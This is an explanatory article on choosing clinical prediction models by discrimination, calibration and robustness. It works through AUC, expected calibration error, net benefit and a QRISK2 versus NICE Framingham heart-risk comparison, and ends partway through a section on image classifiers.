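# Choosing clinical prediction models by accuracy, calibration and robustness

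## What accuracy, calibration and robustness measure

A clinical prediction model is a function f(x) = p that takes a patient's data x, such as age, blood results or an electrocardiogram, and returns the probability p that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Models range from regression equations with a handful of predictors to neural networks with millions of parameters. Since they all return a probability, a hospital can run several on the same patients and compare the results.

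Clinical prediction models are usually compared on three properties. Accuracy, in the loose everyday sense, is how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not, which statisticians call discrimination. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. Robustness is how little a model's performance changes when conditions change, such as the measuring equipment, the hospital or the year. A model can do well on one property and badly on another, so the best model often depends on which property is measured. A hospital that has to choose a single model therefore needs a rule for combining the three.

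An invented example illustrates most of the definitions. Ten patients arrive with chest pain, and a model estimates the probability that each has a blocked coronary artery. Doctors use the estimates to decide whom to send for a scan. Four of the ten patients have a blockage.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Blocked artery | Predicted risk, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | no | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.10 | no | 0.05 |
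| 3 | 0.15 | no | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.20 | no | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.30 | yes | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.40 | no | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.60 | yes | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.70 | no | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.80 | yes | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.90 | yes | 0.45 |

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Doctors intervene when a patient's predicted risk exceeds a decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies patients 7 to 10 as high risk, giving three true positives, one false positive (patient 8), one false negative (patient 5) and five true negatives. Accuracy in the strict sense is the share of correct classifications, here 8 out of 10. It is misleading when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate.

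F1 is a common substitute. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of high-risk patients who are ill) and recall (the share of ill patients whom the model marks as high risk, also called sensitivity). Both are 3/4 in the example, so F1 is 0.75. The calculation leaves out true negatives, so F1 would stay at 0.75 if the example included a thousand more healthy patients with predicted risks near zero, even though the model would correctly rule out a scan for all of them.

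The AUC, or AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The four ill and six healthy patients form 24 pairs. Patients 9 and 10 each score higher than all six healthy patients, which gives 12 correctly ranked pairs. Patient 7 scores higher than five of them and patient 5 higher than four, which adds nine more. The AUC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875.

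The last column halves every probability. The order of the patients is the same, so all 24 comparisons have the same result and the AUC is still 0.875. But at a threshold of 0.5 the model no longer marks anyone as high risk, so accuracy falls to 0.6 and F1 to zero. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing its outputs by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

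Van Calster and colleagues disagree with researchers who call the AUC misleading for rare diseases and prefer measures built on precision and recall. They argue that rarity is a property of the population, whereas the harm of each kind of error depends on the decision being made, and that the AUC was never meant to reflect that harm. They accept, however, that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

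### Calibration and its four levels

The halved model is poorly calibrated. There were four cases, but its ten probabilities add up to only 2.1 expected cases, compared with 4.2 for the original model. This kind of error can matter more than a small difference in AUC, as it did for the British heart-risk scores QRISK2 and NICE Framingham.

In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall rate of the outcome. The original model nearly meets it (0.42 against 0.40).

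Weak calibration requires in addition that the probabilities be neither too extreme nor too timid on average. Analysts check it by fitting a small regression on the log odds, where logit(p) = log(p/(1−p)):

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The coefficient b is the calibration slope, with a target of 1. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and its target is 0. A positive intercept means that the model underestimates risk on average, and a negative one that it overestimates it. In the transIOTA study of 894 women with ovarian tumours, the ADNEX model had an intercept of 0.81. This multiplies every patient's predicted odds by about 2.25, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of about 20%. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out. One model for coronary artery disease had a slope of 0.63 in patients in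 Innsbruck. If a is 0, that slope means that a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 80%, and a predicted 10% to about 20%. Overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its training data, typically produces a slope below 1.

By calibration, most people mean moderate calibration, in which observed risk matches predicted risk at every level. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have the event. The usual check is a calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues in 2019 repeated an earlier suggestion that a curve needs at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without, and they thought it defensible to report only the intercept and slope for small datasets. A good intercept and slope do not guarantee a good curve, because errors in opposite directions at different risk levels can cancel out.

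Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for a group with equal numbers of men and women, and the true risk is 10% for the men and 30% for the women. The prediction matches the group's average risk, so the model is moderately but not strongly calibrated. The 2019 paper calls strong calibration a utopian goal, though checking the calibration curve separately in important subgroups tests for it partially.

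### Computing the expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers tend to compress the calibration curve into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The recipe is to sort patients into bins by predicted risk, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

ECE = Σ (patients in bin / all patients) × |average predicted risk − observed frequency|

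With two bins split at 0.5, the lower bin holds patients 1 to 6. Their average prediction is 0.20, and one of the six has a blocked artery (0.167), a gap of 0.033. The upper bin holds patients 7 to 10. Their average prediction is 0.75, and three of the four have a blocked artery (0.75), so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.033 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.02, which looks excellent, compared with 0.19 for the halved model.

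But the ECE depends on the bins, even when the model and the patients stay the same. Sorting these patients into five bins of two gives gaps of 0.075, 0.175, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, for an ECE of 0.14. With one patient per bin, the ECE rises to 0.30, because the observed frequency in each bin can only be 0 or 1.

Larger samples reduce the upward bias in expected calibration error (ECE) but don't remove it. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model, drew samples of 200 cases and measured ECE with the customary 15 equal-width bins. The measured error was systematically large even though the true error was zero. ECE uses the absolute gap between predicted and observed rates in each bin, so gaps due to chance count as miscalibration and cannot cancel out. Using too few bins has the opposite effect because it averages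 away real errors. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) point out in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that binned ECE can be exactly zero for a miscalibrated model.

The best number of bins therefore grows slowly with the number of patients. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) finds that it is proportional to the cube root of the test-set size, so doubling the number of bins takes eight times as many patients. Clinical samples are often too small for many bins. *Cardio-respiratory deep learning model to predict hospital admission*, a study of 118 emergency patients, used five bins to keep enough people in each and reported an ECE of 0.094. It would take a simulation like Roelofs's to tell how much of that figure is noise.

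A noisy calibration measure can lead to the wrong choice of model. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared which of three recalibration methods (ways to adjust a trained model's probabilities without retraining it) would be selected using each measure. Standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true calibration error for three of the ten classifiers. Another version of ECE did so for seven. It puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and adds bins for as long as observed frequency keeps rising with predicted probability.

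Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that no estimator of calibration error can be accurate for every possible distribution of patients, however large the sample. They propose an alternative without bins, which orders patients by predicted risk and multiplies each patient's prediction error by the next patient's. If the probabilities are right, the products average out to zero. If the model consistently over- or underestimates risk, neighbouring patients have errors of the same sign, so the average is positive. This method works well when miscalibration varies smoothly with risk, which is plausible for most clinical models. A simpler precaution is to report several measures. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reports the calibration slope and intercept alongside the ECE because the ECE depends on the binning.

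ECE also has a flaw that more data would not fix. If all ten chest-pain patients are given the average risk, 0.40, the ECE is zero, because four in ten have a blockage. That is better than the real model's ECE, but the forecast is useless because it cannot distinguish between patients, and its AUC is 0.5. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use this "climatological forecast" to show that calibration alone does not guarantee usefulness. They add that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that rewards honest probabilities. With a strictly proper score, only the true probabilities can achieve the best expected value. The constant forecast also achieves the best ECE, so Van Calster and colleagues (2024) are wrong to list ECE as strictly proper.

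The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The original model scores 0.143, the halved model 0.206 and the constant forecast 0.24. Because the score depends on both discrimination and calibration, it can be used to rank models on the same patients, but it doesn't show which of the two is responsible for a bad score. What counts as a good score also depends on how common the disease is. The 118-patient admission study's score of 0.161 means little without the comparison score of 0.198 for predicting the average risk for everyone.

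### Robustness to what?

Accuracy and calibration have agreed definitions, even if estimates of them are uncertain, but robustness does not. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications and found eight meanings, including tolerance of noisy inputs, missing data, wrong labels in the training set, changes in how developers train the model, new populations and deliberate attacks. A claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the change the model tolerates. Five kinds of change matter most when a hospital chooses a model.

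Perturbed inputs, such as a falsely high blood-test reading or a blurred scan, are the most common subject in that review, at 27% of the cases it catalogued. If such an error raised the predicted risk of patient 6, who is healthy, from 0.40 to 0.65, that patient would outrank patient 7, who is ill, and the AUC would fall from 0.875 to 0.833. If the error instead raised all ten risks without changing their order, the AUC would stay the same but the calibration would change. A robustness claim must therefore also specify which measure is supposed to stay stable. ASD-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of autism-screening models, defines its own robustness formula.

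Moving a model to a new hospital changes the patients, how staff take measurements and how they define the disease, all at once. *Beyond AUC* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2026) calls a test at another centre geographical validation and describes it as stricter than temporal validation, which uses later patients from the same centre. It uses the term transportability when the new population differs in make-up, for instance in ethnicity or stage of disease. Moving a model can damage calibration more than ranking. In *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.210 when researchers tested an electrocardiogram model on data from another source. They warned against taking the model's retained AUC as a sign that its absolute risks were reliable.

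A model's performance can also worsen over time within one hospital. Fertility clinics in Europe, for example, began transferring fewer embryos per treatment and freezing more for later, and such shifts can make a model that predicts the chance of a live birth less reliable.

Changed prevalence is a special case, because arithmetic can sometimes repair it. Assume that ill patients look the same everywhere, and healthy ones too, and that only the proportion of ill patients differs. Statisticians call this label shift. Bayes' rule then gives the correction, in odds:

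new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new place / odds of disease in the old place)

If the chest-pain model, built where 40% of patients have a blockage, is used in a clinic where 10% do, the correction multiplies each patient's predicted odds by (1/9) / (4/6) = 1/6. Patient 7's risk of 0.60 is odds of 1.5, which become 0.25, a risk of 0.20. Everyone's odds are multiplied by the same factor, so the patients' ranking doesn't change. The correction assumes that patients with a blockage look the same in both places, which is a strong assumption because a clinic with fewer cases often has milder ones.

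Finally, retraining changes the model itself. Developers who train the same neural network twice from different random starting points may get two models with equal AUCs, one giving patient 5 a risk of 0.30 and the other 0.15. Averages over many patients hide such differences, which can change a patient's care when the two risks fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold.

### From the costs of errors to a threshold and net benefit

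The threshold of 0.5 used above was arbitrary. A defensible one comes from the harm of each kind of error. Let H be the harm of intervening on a healthy patient, compared with leaving that patient alone, and B the benefit of intervening on an ill one, compared with missing the illness. For a patient whose risk is p, intervening brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the threshold t, and solving for it gives

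t = H / (H + B), or equivalently t / (1 − t) = H / B

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate a threshold for ADNEX, measuring harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness. They put it at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors detect and treat, 5 for unneeded surgery and 0 for a healthy woman left alone. Then B is 95 − 15 = 80, H is 5, and the threshold is 5/85, about 6%. Minimising the number of misclassified women would have given a threshold of 31%. Minimising misclassifications treats both errors as equally bad, and in their data it cut the share of cancers caught from 98% to 88%. The harm values are judgements that differ between patients and health systems, and clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. Wynants and colleagues therefore advise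 treating the threshold as separate from the model and testing a model at several thresholds.

Net benefit applies this reasoning to a whole group of patients:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a trader's net profit. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure in a foreign currency, and the odds at the threshold are the exchange rate. A net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 ill patients in every 100 with no false alarms. The standards of comparison are intervening on everyone and intervening on no one, and a model that beats neither is not worth using at that threshold.

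Suppose doctors regard a missed blockage as four times as bad as an unneeded scan. The threshold is then 0.20 and the exchange rate 1/4. Seven of the ten patients reach the threshold, four ill and three healthy, so the original model's net benefit is 0.4 − 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.325. Scanning everyone gives 0.4 − 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.25. The halved model flags only five patients, three ill and two healthy, so its net benefit is 0.3 − 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.25, the same as scanning everyone, even though its AUC is still 0.875.

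Calibration therefore matters most around the threshold. Flores and his co-authors observe that a model can support the best decisions even if its probabilities are wrong elsewhere, as long as patients whose true risk is above the threshold get predictions above it and the rest get predictions below. If the prevalence or the costs are uncertain, the model's probabilities need to be right across the whole range where the threshold might fall.

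The choice of measure can determine whether a model appears to have improved. In the 2024 study of ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model, whose probabilities had been too low, on the same 894 women. ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017, an optimistic figure because the adjustment and the test used the same data. The AUC stayed at 0.911, but at the 10% threshold accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76. The higher probabilities put more women above the threshold, so the model caught about 13 more cancers and raised about 105 more false alarms. A 10% threshold treats finding one cancer as worth nine false alarms, so the change was very slightly beneficial, and net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444. F1 does not apply this weighting. Of the 32 measures in the review, it was the only one to fail both of the review's tests: that a measure should favour correct probabilities,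 and that it should either leave out the consequences of errors or weigh them properly. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the review, keeps that judgement.

### Four ways to combine the measures

Net benefit combines discrimination and calibration at a given threshold, but it is calculated on one set of patients and does not measure how a model performs when the patients change. A hospital that also cares about robustness therefore has several numbers to compare for each model. The following example uses three invented models and measures robustness by how much AUC a model loses when it moves to a second hospital.

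| Model | AUC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | AUC lost at second hospital (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Y | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Z | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Y dominates Z because it has a higher AUC and a lower ECE, and they tie on robustness. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, since X ranks patients better but Y is better calibrated and more robust. The models that no other model dominates, here X and Y, make up the Pareto front.

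Keeping only the models on the Pareto front is the least controversial way to combine measures, because it requires no view on which measure matters more. For the same reason, it seldom leaves a single model, and the more measures a hospital adds, the fewer models it rules out. It works best as a first filter. Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting with the human-touch*, compared 11 models that outline bones and implants on CT scans, kept those on the front for performance and small size, and then tested only these with instructions from human users. All of them were sensitive to variations in the instructions. The filter did not include this sensitivity, so we can't tell from the study whether any of the discarded models would have been less sensitive.

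A floor, by contrast, is a minimum standard on one measure that no strength elsewhere can make up for. If the hospital requires an AUC of at least 0.80, an ECE of at most 0.05 and a loss of at most 0.05, then X fails two of the requirements despite having the best AUC, while Y and Z pass. Floors are well suited to a viability screen, which sorts models into deployable and not deployable. They are easy to state and audit, but they can let through a dominated model such as Z, and a small measurement error can change whether a model passes. This is a real danger with ECE, because changing the number of bins can move a model across the threshold.

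A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, which lets strength on one measure offset weakness on another. Subtracting ECE and the AUC loss from the AUC, all with equal weight, puts Y first with 0.80, against 0.76 for both X and Z. Giving the two penalties a quarter of the weight puts X first, 0.865 to 0.845. The weights are exchange rates, like the one in net benefit, but that rate comes from the harms of two errors, which doctors can discuss. There is no comparable basis for deciding how much AUC a point of ECE is worth, and Flores and colleagues note that the two are hard to reason about together because their units differ. The proposal to accept moderate robustness when calibration is strong is a compensatory rule without numerical weights, unless "moderate" means above a fixed minimum.

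The remaining option is to rank by one measure and use the others only to break ties. If AUC comes first, X wins, and it would still win if its lead were 0.001 and its calibration very poor. Hospitals can make the rule less strict by treating AUCs within some margin as tied. With a margin of 0.05, all three models tie and Y wins on calibration. The margin has to be measured from the highest AUC. If models are compared in pairs instead, X may tie with Y and Y with Z while X and Z are too far apart to tie, and the ranking can then form a cycle in which each model beats one of the others and loses to the other.

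## Two heart-disease risk scores with nearly the same AUC

British family doctors use risk scores to decide which patients should have treatment, such as statins, to prevent heart attacks and strokes. For years the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which issues treatment guidance, recommended its own adjusted version of an American equation, the Framingham score. In February 2010 it withdrew the recommendation because a British score, QRISK, had predicted better, and it left doctors free to choose which score to use. Both scores estimate the probability that a patient will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. Doctors at the time regarded 20% or more as high risk.

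*Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) compared NICE Framingham with QRISK2-2011, then the latest version of the British score. It used the records of about 2 million patients at 364 general practices who had no cardiovascular disease or statin prescription at the start. During follow-up, 93,564 of them were first diagnosed with cardiovascular disease. Framingham uses a few standard predictors, such as age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. QRISK2 adds others, including ethnicity, family history, body mass index and neighbourhood deprivation.

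The AUCs for patients aged 35 to 74, the range that both scores cover, were:

| | QRISK2 | NICE Framingham |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.771 | 0.750 |
| Women | 0.802 | 0.776 |

QRISK2 has a higher AUC than Framingham, by 0.021 in men and 0.026 in women, so anyone choosing by AUC alone would pick QRISK2. The 2019 paper on calibration by Van Calster and colleagues reports the reverse order, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, as an example of a model with a higher AUC being less useful than a well-calibrated rival. However, those figures are QRISK2's AUC in men and Framingham's AUC in women. Both scores have higher AUCs in women than in men, so the mismatched comparison makes Framingham appear to have the higher AUC.

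The scores differed much more in calibration than in AUC. Framingham overestimated men's risk by about 5 percentage points at every age, so a man with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of roughly 15%. In women, observed risk curved upwards with age while Framingham's predictions rose in a straight line. QRISK2's predictions agreed well with observed risk except in the tenth of patients with the highest predictions. An error like Framingham's in men does not affect the AUC, just as halving the risks did not affect it in the chest-pain example.

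### What the overestimate does to treatment

Collins and Altman counted how many men in every 1,000 each score would label high risk, and how many of those men had a cardiovascular event during follow-up.

| Score and threshold | Men at high risk | Events among them | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2, 20% | 110 | 18 | 36 |
| NICE Framingham, 20% | 206 | 27 | 27 |
| QRISK2, 15% | 191 | 27 | 27 |

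At the 20% threshold, Framingham selects 96 more men for treatment than QRISK2 and finds 9 more events. The other 87 men would receive treatment without having had an event, which is nearly ten unnecessary treatments for each extra event found. A 20% threshold implies that doctors accept up to four unnecessary treatments per event. The comparison somewhat overstates Framingham's unnecessary treatments, because half the patients had less than six years of follow-up and some of the 87 men would have had an event within ten years.

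QRISK2 still has the higher net benefit when the calculation allows for incomplete follow-up. At the 20% threshold, its advantage in men is equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 with no increase in unnecessary treatment. If finding one case is worth avoiding four unnecessary treatments, that is equivalent to sparing 20 men per 1,000 an unnecessary treatment. In women, compared with treating no one, QRISK2 was equivalent to finding two more cases per 1,000 with no unnecessary treatment, and Framingham had no net benefit.

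Framingham caught half of the men's events and QRISK2 caught a third. Missing two-thirds of events is a serious weakness in a screening tool, but lowering QRISK2's threshold to 15% gives it the same sensitivity as Framingham (third row of the table). Doctors would then treat 15 fewer men per 1,000 than with Framingham. So about 81 of the 96 extra men Framingham selects are due to what is in effect a lower threshold, and only 15 to poorer ranking. The result is much the same with Framingham at 15% and QRISK2 at 10%, where Framingham selects 322 men and finds 36 events, and QRISK2 selects 309 and finds 38.

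A lower threshold may even be the better policy. Collins and Altman thought the 20% threshold might need revisiting, probably with different values for men and women. But doctors who used Framingham at 20% were treating men at an actual risk of about 15% without having decided to lower the threshold. Collins and Altman recommended at least updating and recalibrating Framingham for the British population before considering it alongside QRISK2.

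### When a model is worse than no model

In *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is lower than treating everyone or treating no one. They simulated models with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998 and outcome rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, then distorted the predicted probabilities without changing how patients ranked by risk.

In one of their settings, 20% of patients have the outcome and the model's AUC is 0.76. The distorted version multiplies everyone's odds by about 2.7, so a true risk of 20% becomes a prediction of 40%. Their assumptions about how risk is distributed are simple enough to calculate the net benefits directly:

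| Policy | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated model | 0.126 | 0.026 |
| Same model, overestimating risk | 0.117 | −0.029 |
| Treat everyone | 0.111 | −0.333 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

At the 40% threshold, the distorted model recommends treatment for patients whose true risk is only about 20%. Treating them is expected to do more harm than good, and there are enough of them that using the model is worse than treating no one. At the 10% threshold, the model recommends treatment for anyone with a true risk above about 4%, which is nearly everyone. This does little harm, because treating everyone is a reasonable policy when the average risk is twice the threshold.

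The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Van Calster and Vickers found that overestimation could make a model harmful at thresholds above the outcome rate, and underestimation could make it harmful at thresholds below that rate. Predictions that were too spread out (a calibration slope below 1) could make a model harmful on either side of the outcome rate. Predictions that were not spread out enough lowered net benefit but never made a model harmful. Miscalibration had less effect when the AUC was high or the threshold was close to the outcome rate.

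NICE Framingham falls in the dangerous region for men because it overestimates risk and the 20% threshold is well above the ten-year rate of cardiovascular disease among men in the British data, which was roughly 9%. Van Calster and Vickers cite it as harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher. Collins and Altman themselves concluded only that it had no clinical benefit at the current threshold.

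The simulations also show that a model with a higher AUC can have a lower net benefit than one with a lower AUC, which the misquoted AUCs could not show. Van Calster and Vickers added a second predictor to the model above, which raised its AUC from 0.76 to 0.785. If the extended model overestimates the odds by the same factor of 2.7, its net benefit at the 40% threshold is −0.013, compared with 0.026 for the well-calibrated model with the lower AUC.

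Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in real patients with testicular cancer. After chemotherapy, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation is pointless if only benign tissue remains. They built a model on 150 Norwegian patients to predict benign tissue and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. Benign tissue was much rarer there (27% against 52%), the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope was 0.53. At thresholds between 65% and 90%, using the model was worse than assuming that nobody's tissue was benign. Those thresholds are plausible because a surgeon would want to be fairly sure the tissue was benign before leaving the nodes in place. Recalibration removed the harm, though they fitted and tested it on the same Indiana patients.

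Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015) argue in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* that moderate calibration is enough to rule out harm. Moderate calibration means that observed risk equals predicted risk at every level. Every group the model selects then has an actual risk at or above the threshold, so treating it does at least as much good as harm, while every group it passes over has a risk below the threshold, so treating it would do more harm than good. The model therefore can't do worse than treating no one or treating everyone, however low its AUC. This guarantee covers only patients like those on whom the calibration was checked, so the Norwegian model would have needed to be well calibrated for patients in Indiana to be covered there.

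### Which measures to report

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the final version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. Seventeen measures pass both of the tests that F1 fails, but the guidance recommends that every study of a medical prediction model report just four things:

- the AUC
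- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, plotted over the range of reasonable thresholds (a decision curve)
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the outcome.

Collins and Altman's 2012 paper already included the first three. The guidance treats the expected calibration error (ECE) as optional because it does not show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk, which is a serious omission given the simulations above. Two models with the same ECE, one overestimating risk and the other underestimating it, can be harmful at different thresholds. A hospital that knows only the ECE cannot tell which model is safe at its own threshold.

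ADNEX, the ovarian-tumour model, underestimated risk but was still useful. In the 894 women of the test data, there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted, and its calibration curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal. The recommended threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, far below the 49% of women who had cancer. Underestimation at a threshold below the outcome rate is one of the two situations in which Van Calster and Vickers found harm. At 10%, however, ADNEX selected 578 women, 414 with cancer and 164 without, and missed 20 cancers. Its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery on everyone, and it beat both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Its AUC of 0.91 probably limited the harm, since miscalibration matters less when a model separates patients well.

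Recalibrating ADNEX barely changed its net benefit at 10%. A 10% threshold implies that one missed cancer counts as much as nine false positives. Another calculation in the guidance used that weighting to find the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors in these data. That threshold was 6% for the original probabilities and 15% for the recalibrated ones, and the total was the same for both. A hospital could thus make equally good decisions with the uncorrected model by moving the threshold, much as doctors could have raised Framingham's. But it would need outcome data to know how far to move it, and doctors would still give women risk estimates that were too low.

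According to the guidance, calibration matters most when researchers test a model on patients from a new setting, because a model's average prediction is usually about right in the population used to develop it. Good calibration on the developer's own held-out patients is therefore weak evidence that the model will be well calibrated at another hospital. The guidance also advises comparing models on the same patients, because AUCs from different populations are not comparable, as the mix-up between men and women in the heart-risk example shows.

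Many studies still omit calibration. Barreñada (2025) could not assess it in a meta-analysis of ADNEX and an older index because most of the studies had not reported it.

### Cancer survival models in 2026

Newer models have the same problem. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, Ghawami (2026) audited neural networks that use microscope images of tumours and genetic data to predict how long cancer patients will survive. Developers usually judge these models by the concordance index alone. This index is the equivalent of the AUC for survival times and measures how often a model ranks a pair of patients in the right order.

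Ghawami tested calibration at the time by which half of the observed deaths had occurred. The test groups patients by predicted survival, compares predicted and observed survival in each group, and rejects calibration if the differences are too large to be due to chance. Ghawami divided the patients for each cancer into five parts and tested each model on each part. After a correction for multiple testing, 166 of the 290 tests rejected calibration.

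The most direct evidence comes from three models that Ghawami trained on 1,004 breast cancer patients, where 12 of 15 tests rejected calibration. The other 275 tests cover 11 model designs and five types of cancer, and 154 of them rejected calibration. These tests are weaker evidence because the models produced only risk scores, which Ghawami had to convert into survival probabilities with a standard formula. The formula assumes that the ratio between two patients' risks of dying stays constant over time, and it may have caused some of the miscalibration.

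The test also rejects calibration too often in small samples. Ghawami estimated that it would wrongly reject a perfectly calibrated model 17% to 21% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Even at a false rejection rate of 20%, however, only about 58 of the 290 tests would have failed by chance. The tests aren't independent, because the 11 designs share the same patients, but miscalibration does appear to be common. Its severity is unclear because the audit used a version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which doesn't measure the size of the error. Van Calster and colleagues advised against the test in 2019 partly for that reason.

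Models that ranked patients well could still be poorly calibrated. MCAT had a concordance index of 0.817 for brain tumours, the highest in the audit, but failed all five calibration tests there. How a model combined images with genetic data made a large difference. Designs that used one source to scale the other up or down (gating) failed 19 of 75 tests. Designs that joined the two sets of data end to end failed 60, and those that multiplied every feature of one by every feature of the other failed 54. Ghawami suggests that the more complex combinations have more room to overfit, but the audit did not test this explanation.

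Ghawami tried recalibration only on the three breast cancer models, where it recovered much of the loss. The method, Platt scaling, fits a two-parameter curve like the regression behind the calibration intercept and slope. Ghawami fitted it on four parts of the data and tested it on the fifth. Before the correction for multiple tests, failures fell from 14 to 6 out of 15, while the ranking of patients, and so the concordance index, did not change. One model went from five failures to one, but another went only from four to three. A more flexible method, isotonic regression, left 12 failures, probably because it overfitted the small samples.

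### One country's data

The heart-risk comparison gives little evidence about robustness to a change of country, because Collins and Altman tested both scores only on British patients. Researchers had developed QRISK2 on other British general-practice records, whereas Framingham came from the United States. Framingham may therefore have overestimated risk because it was applied to a new population, and QRISK2 was not tested in that way. *The unrecognized burden of cardiovascular risk factors in women*, a study of patients with endometrial cancer, notes that doctors in other countries seldom use QRISK2 because its risk estimates may be poorly calibrated there.

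The records also lacked a cholesterol ratio, which both scores use, for about 78% of patients. Collins and Altman filled in missing data with statistical estimates, so the results may not carry over exactly to a clinic that measures cholesterol in everyone.

NICE now recommends a newer version, QRISK3, in its 2023 guideline. According to *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*, NICE accepts that doctors may have to keep using QRISK2 until their computer systems are updated. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models*, a more recent comparison, again used British participants, from the UK Biobank study. A fairer test of robustness would measure how much the AUC and calibration of QRISK2 and Framingham each worsen in a country where neither was developed.

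## Whether the three properties compete: evidence from image classifiers

Two risk scores, or a few cancer models, are too few to show whether more accurate models are generally worse calibrated or less robust. Developers of image classifiers publish their trained networks, so researchers can compare hundreds of them on the same photographs. Their studies often contradict each other, partly because they cover different models.

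### 326 models and nine qualities

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 published models on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured nine qualities:

- accuracy, the share of photographs a model classifies correctly
- robustness to adversarial inputs (tiny changes computed to cause errors), to corrupted images (such as heavy compression) and to unfamiliar images (such as sketches), counted as three qualities
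- calibration error
- class balance, or how evenly a model performs across categories
- object focus, or how little it relies on the background
- shape bias, or how far it relies on shape instead of texture
- the number of parameters, as a stand-in for computing cost.

Each robustness score is the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on ordinary ones, so 0.7 means a model keeps 70% of its accuracy. The calibration error combines ECE with a variant that averages over all 1,000 categories. Models give most categories a probability near zero, so the combined figure is very small (typically about 0.005) and not comparable with an ordinary ECE.

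Most of the qualities improved together, but calibration was the exception. More accurate models tended to be more robust to adversarial and unfamiliar images, and they relied less on backgrounds. Hesse and colleagues report that more accurate models had lower calibration error (p < 0.05), but elsewhere they leave accuracy off their list of qualities significantly correlated with calibration. With 326 models, a rank correlation of about 0.11 is significant at that level, so the link may be very weak.

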